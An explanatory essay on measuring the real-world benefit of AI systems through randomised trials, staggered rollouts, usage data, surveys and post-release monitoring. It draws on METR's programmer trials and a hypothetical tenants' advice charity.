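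Significant results from small trials need careful reading. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a trial with five participants and 20 published papers, people reproduced the papers' computations faster with an AI agent than by hand. All five participants were co-authors of the study and knew when they were using AI, so they may have unintentionally tried harder with it. The team published detailed session logs, so others can look for signs of this.

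### What to randomise

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out 33 guidelines for the full trial. One of the first decisions is whether to assign AI to tasks, people or whole teams.

| What the researchers randomise | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Each person's work with AI is compared with the same person's work without it, so few people are needed | People may hold back tasks they want to do with AI |
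| People | Participants can settle into one way of working | People who dislike their assignment may refuse or drop out |
| Teams or clinics | Colleagues don't pass AI advice to the control group | The trial needs many more participants |

The guidelines recommend choosing the unit of randomisation according to how easily the AI's effects spread. If two advisers share an office and discuss every case, giving the system to only one will affect both. If they work in different towns, the charity can randomise individual advisers and avoid paying for a larger trial.

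In a trial with fewer than 500 people, the guidelines recommend first measuring everyone's experience with AI and skill at the task, then randomising separately within each level. Otherwise one group could end up with most of the experts by chance.

Where there is no earlier evidence about the size of the effect, the guidelines suggest planning for a difference of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, with a significance level of 0.5%. The number of people needed in each group is then:

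*n* = 2 × (2.81 + 0.84)² / *d*²

where *d* is the difference in standard deviations. This gives about 170 to 300 people per group. Finding out whether AI helps novices more than experts takes roughly four times as many.

### Analysing everyone as assigned

Some people who have access to an AI system never use it, and leaving them out of the analysis can make a system that has no effect appear to help. Suppose 70% of tenants have simple cases, of which 40% end well, and 30% have difficult cases, of which 10% end well. Overall, 31% of cases end well. The charity offers half of the tenants a system that has no effect, and only those with simple cases use it. Among the users, 40% of cases end well, compared with 31% in the whole control group, so the system appears to help nine more tenants in every 100.

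Under the guidelines, the main analysis therefore compares everyone offered AI with everyone not offered it, whatever they did afterwards. This intention-to-treat analysis measures the effect of offering the system, which is what the charity controls.

It is getting harder to keep a control group from using AI, because anyone can open a chatbot on a phone. Suppose AI raises a tenant's chance of a good outcome from 31% to 41%, but only 70% of the AI group use it and 20% of the control group find an equally good chatbot themselves. On average, a trial would then find good outcomes for 38% of the AI group and 33% of the control group, a difference of 5 percentage points instead of 10.

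| | Control group | AI group | Tenants needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone does as assigned | 31% | 41% | 360 |
| 70% and 20% use AI | 33% | 38% | 1,430 |

The measured benefit is half as large, so the trial needs four times as many tenants for 80% power at the usual 5% significance level. To estimate the effect on tenants whose use of AI depended on their assignment, the charity can divide the five-point benefit by the 50-point difference in use, which gives ten points. This assumes that the offer affects tenants only by changing whether they use AI.

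Researchers can reduce the problem by blocking AI tools on the control group's computers or logging who used which tools. The guidelines also recommend giving both groups the same screen layout, with the AI features turned off for the control group, so that nobody mistakes the effect of better software for the effect of AI. Both groups may need training in AI. Interviewees for *STREAM (ChemBio)* noted that people given AI often use it less than researchers expect.

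A control group without AI may no longer be the right comparison. If advisers already use a general chatbot every day, the charity needs to know whether the new system is better than that chatbot. It could let the control group work as usual, and it could record what they use.

### Fixing the model version

An AI provider may update its model during a trial, so the guidelines recommend that every participant use the same version throughout. If the provider updates the model anyway, the trial's result is an average over two versions, and it is hard to tell which one the result describes.

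Pinning the model version gives a clear result, but the model may be out of date when the trial ends. A charity that plans to use whatever version the provider currently offers could instead test the service with its updates included. That trial would be closer to the charity's real choice but harder for others to repeat.

The guidelines also include a template for reporting the result. It covers the people and tasks, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect with its interval, the comparison and the period, and includes a statement that any broader claim needs more evidence. Filling it in is a quick way to notice an overclaim.

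Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines produces better studies, as their authors acknowledge. They also doubt that a reduced version would work, because a gap in one area can undermine the rest. That seems too strict for small organisations. A charity that randomises properly and analyses every tenant in the group they were assigned to has avoided some of the worst errors, even if it never publishes its code.

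### METR's trials of programmers

METR's two trials of AI coding tools followed many of these rules, and the second still ran into serious trouble. In the first, which ran from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects. METR then randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. The second trial began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports both sets of results:

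| Trial | Change in time per task when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Later trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Later trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The first result also surprised the developers, who thought AI had made them about 20% faster. Stated using the template, the finding is that experienced developers working on projects they knew well took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use the AI tools of early 2025. This isn't evidence that AI slows programmers in general, and we can infer very little from it about the agents of late 2026.

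METR considers the apparent reversal in the later figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that each take five hours by hand. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to one hour each.

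| Tasks submitted | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Measured saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 50 | 34 | 32% |
| All but two of the four that AI speeds up | 40 | 32 | 20% |
| Only the six that AI doesn't speed up | 30 | 30 | None |

Randomisation can't fix this, because developers remove the tasks before METR assigns them. The comparison is still fair for the remaining tasks, so the problem affects external validity. Other problems threatened internal validity. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, which made their hours hard to count. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so some of the reluctance may have been about money.

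METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates. That is likely, but the developers' expectations are an imperfect guide to how much larger. TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developers could therefore tell to some extent where AI would help, but the gain on those tasks was still modest. It may have been larger on the tasks they held back from the experiment.

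### Newer results on better models

METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. In the pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, every participant had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly assigned each of them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

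Fixing the task prevents developers from choosing what to submit, and comparing two models removes the main reason to refuse. But this design can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. The pilot also used a single task with a clear numerical target, the kind of work AI agents tend to do well.

Data from ordinary programming suggest the opposite. For about two and a half weeks from 12 June 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5, and most of its users in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, went back to Opus 4.8. According to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the research, this barely changed how much of the developers' work their projects accepted. The study itself, Hua's *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026), also looked at upgrades to newer models,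 which raised benchmark scores by 5 to 18 points without a matching rise in the work that developers kept. The share of submissions that failed automated checks hardly changed either (+0.3 points, interval −1.4 to +2.0).

Both results can be right. METR used Opus 4.6 as the older model, while the developers mostly fell back on Opus 4.8. More importantly, a faster script counts as soon as it runs, while a change to shared software has to wait for someone to review it. Developers could also have put off their hardest work until Fable 5 came back. Hua's data are observational, so they can't separate these explanations.

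*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides independent evidence for the delay in review. It covers 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools increased coding productivity, but the firms' software output didn't rise to match. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. A trial that measured only coding time would have missed these effects.

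### Whether trials are too slow and too expensive

The strongest objection to staged testing is that the model will be obsolete before the stages are over. Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site laboratory trial was running. Righetti, who helped run it, accepts that a trial for every release is not feasible. In a post for METR, Righetti proposes running a trial about every six months and using the results to check the benchmarks, which developers would still run on each new model.

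Cost seems to be the weaker objection. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million. Righetti puts one well-known biology benchmark at $2.9 million and another at an estimated $0.4 million, and notes that models now often overtake benchmarks within months. Most of a trial's cost is fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap once the participants are there. People who know how to run a trial are scarcer than money, since this one took a team of four more than a year. Still, $1.9 million is a lot for a charity or a university, though trivial for a leading AI company.

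Regular trials would slowly give researchers the data they need to relate benchmark gains to real gains. At two trials a year, collecting the eight in the earlier example of a surrogate would take four years. Testing three models in each trial would be quicker, though results that share a control group aren't fully independent. Righetti also suggests a continuous trial, in which new participants keep joining as new models appear.

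How quickly a trial goes out of date depends on what it measured. The 19% slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. A finding that code review limits output could remain relevant much longer, and so could the success rate of people without AI, which Righetti considers one of the most useful results of the Active Site trial. I think trials are more useful if they record where the benefit disappears as well as whether there is one. An organisation can then repeat only the affected stage when a new model arrives, for example with another silent run.

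The position paper and Righetti disagree less than they seem to, since both call for better evidence than benchmarks before an important decision. The position paper is about clinical AI, where a hospital can usually wait for a prospective study. Righetti writes about AI companies that release models every few months, and allows release before the trial only if the company can tighten its safeguards afterwards and the risk in the meantime is tolerable.

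Few medical AI products reach a clinical trial. *Transforming sepsis management* cites reviews that found that fewer than 10% of FDA-approved AI devices were supported by prospective clinical trials.

### Learning from a staggered rollout

An organisation that has already decided to deploy a system can introduce it in stages to learn whether it works. For example, the charity could give the system to half of its offices in January and the rest in July.

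| Offices | Good outcomes before January | Good outcomes, January to June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start in January | 40% | 46% | 6 points |
| Start in July | 41% | 43% | 2 points |

Something other than the system, perhaps a change in the law, seems to have added about two points everywhere, so the estimated benefit is four points. This method, difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups of offices would have changed by the same amount without the system.

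That assumption is doubtful if the keenest offices go first. Chen and Stratton had to rely on the dates that firms chose, and firms that adopt early may be improving faster anyway. The charity can avoid this problem by drawing the order at random, which costs almost nothing. This is probably the best value of all the designs here for an organisation that can't afford a separate trial, though it needs enough offices for chance differences to even out.

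*DEPLOYR* suggests another method for systems that raise an alert only above a certain risk score, which is to compare patients just above and just below that score. If the cutoff is 70, patients who score 69 and 71 are nearly alike, but doctors see an alert only for those who score 71. A difference in outcomes between the two groups is good evidence of the alert's effect on patients near the cutoff, but not of its effect on patients who score 95.

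### What usage data and surveys can add

AI companies have detailed records of their own work, but turning these into a measure of benefit takes strong assumptions. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated what this means for research, using a standard economic formula:

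increase in research output = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding)

If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and AI helps only with coding, then eight times as much code leads to 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as much research. Kwa found that this result hardly changes if code and other work are easier or harder to substitute for each other than the formula assumes.

The estimate depends much more on the value of the extra code. In METR's first trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, though this figure is very uncertain. If the same is true at Anthropic, the eightfold increase shrinks to about 4.4-fold, and the increase in research to about 2.1-fold. Researchers may also be writing code they wouldn't have bothered with before. Kwa's best guess is about 2.5, and others at METR disagree with the analysis.

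An outside assessor with better data could narrow this down, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Surveys cost even less. METR asked 349 technical workers about AI between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. People may be doing more of the tasks that AI makes easy, such as building dashboards that few people need. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains, perhaps because they knew how badly the developers in the first trial had misjudged theirs. Surveys are useful for finding out what people do with AI, but I wouldn't base a purchase on the size of the gains they report.

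### Monitoring after release

Even after a good trial, the system's users, its inputs and the provider's model continue to change. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends watching for falling performance, unequal results between groups of patients, safety incidents and changes in medical practice. The guidelines also recommend watching for harms that may appear only after long use, such as people losing skills or trusting the system too much.

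Small declines take a long time to detect. If a system's accuracy falls from 80% to 75%, the charity needs to check about 530 cases to have an 80% chance of noticing, which takes three months at 40 cases a week. A quicker safeguard is to keep a fixed set of past cases and rerun them whenever the provider changes the model, though this won't reveal a change in the kinds of cases tenants bring.

A successful system can also make its own results hard to interpret. If an alert leads doctors to treat a patient who then stays well, the records show an alert and no illness, which looks like a false alarm. Comparing records from before and after release could therefore suggest that the system has got worse when it is preventing harm. Where it is ethical, evaluators can keep a small random share of cases without the system and continue to compare outcomes.

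*Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many calls for clear ownership, reporting channels and rules for retiring a model, but little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor, adapt or retire models. Before releasing the system, the charity could name the person who is allowed to switch it off and the result that would require doing so.

A staged deployment also needs a plan for losing access to the AI system. Users of Fable 5 lost access almost overnight, but they could go back to Opus 4.8. A charity whose advisers no longer work without AI may have no fallback, so it is worth having them handle some cases unaided from time to time.
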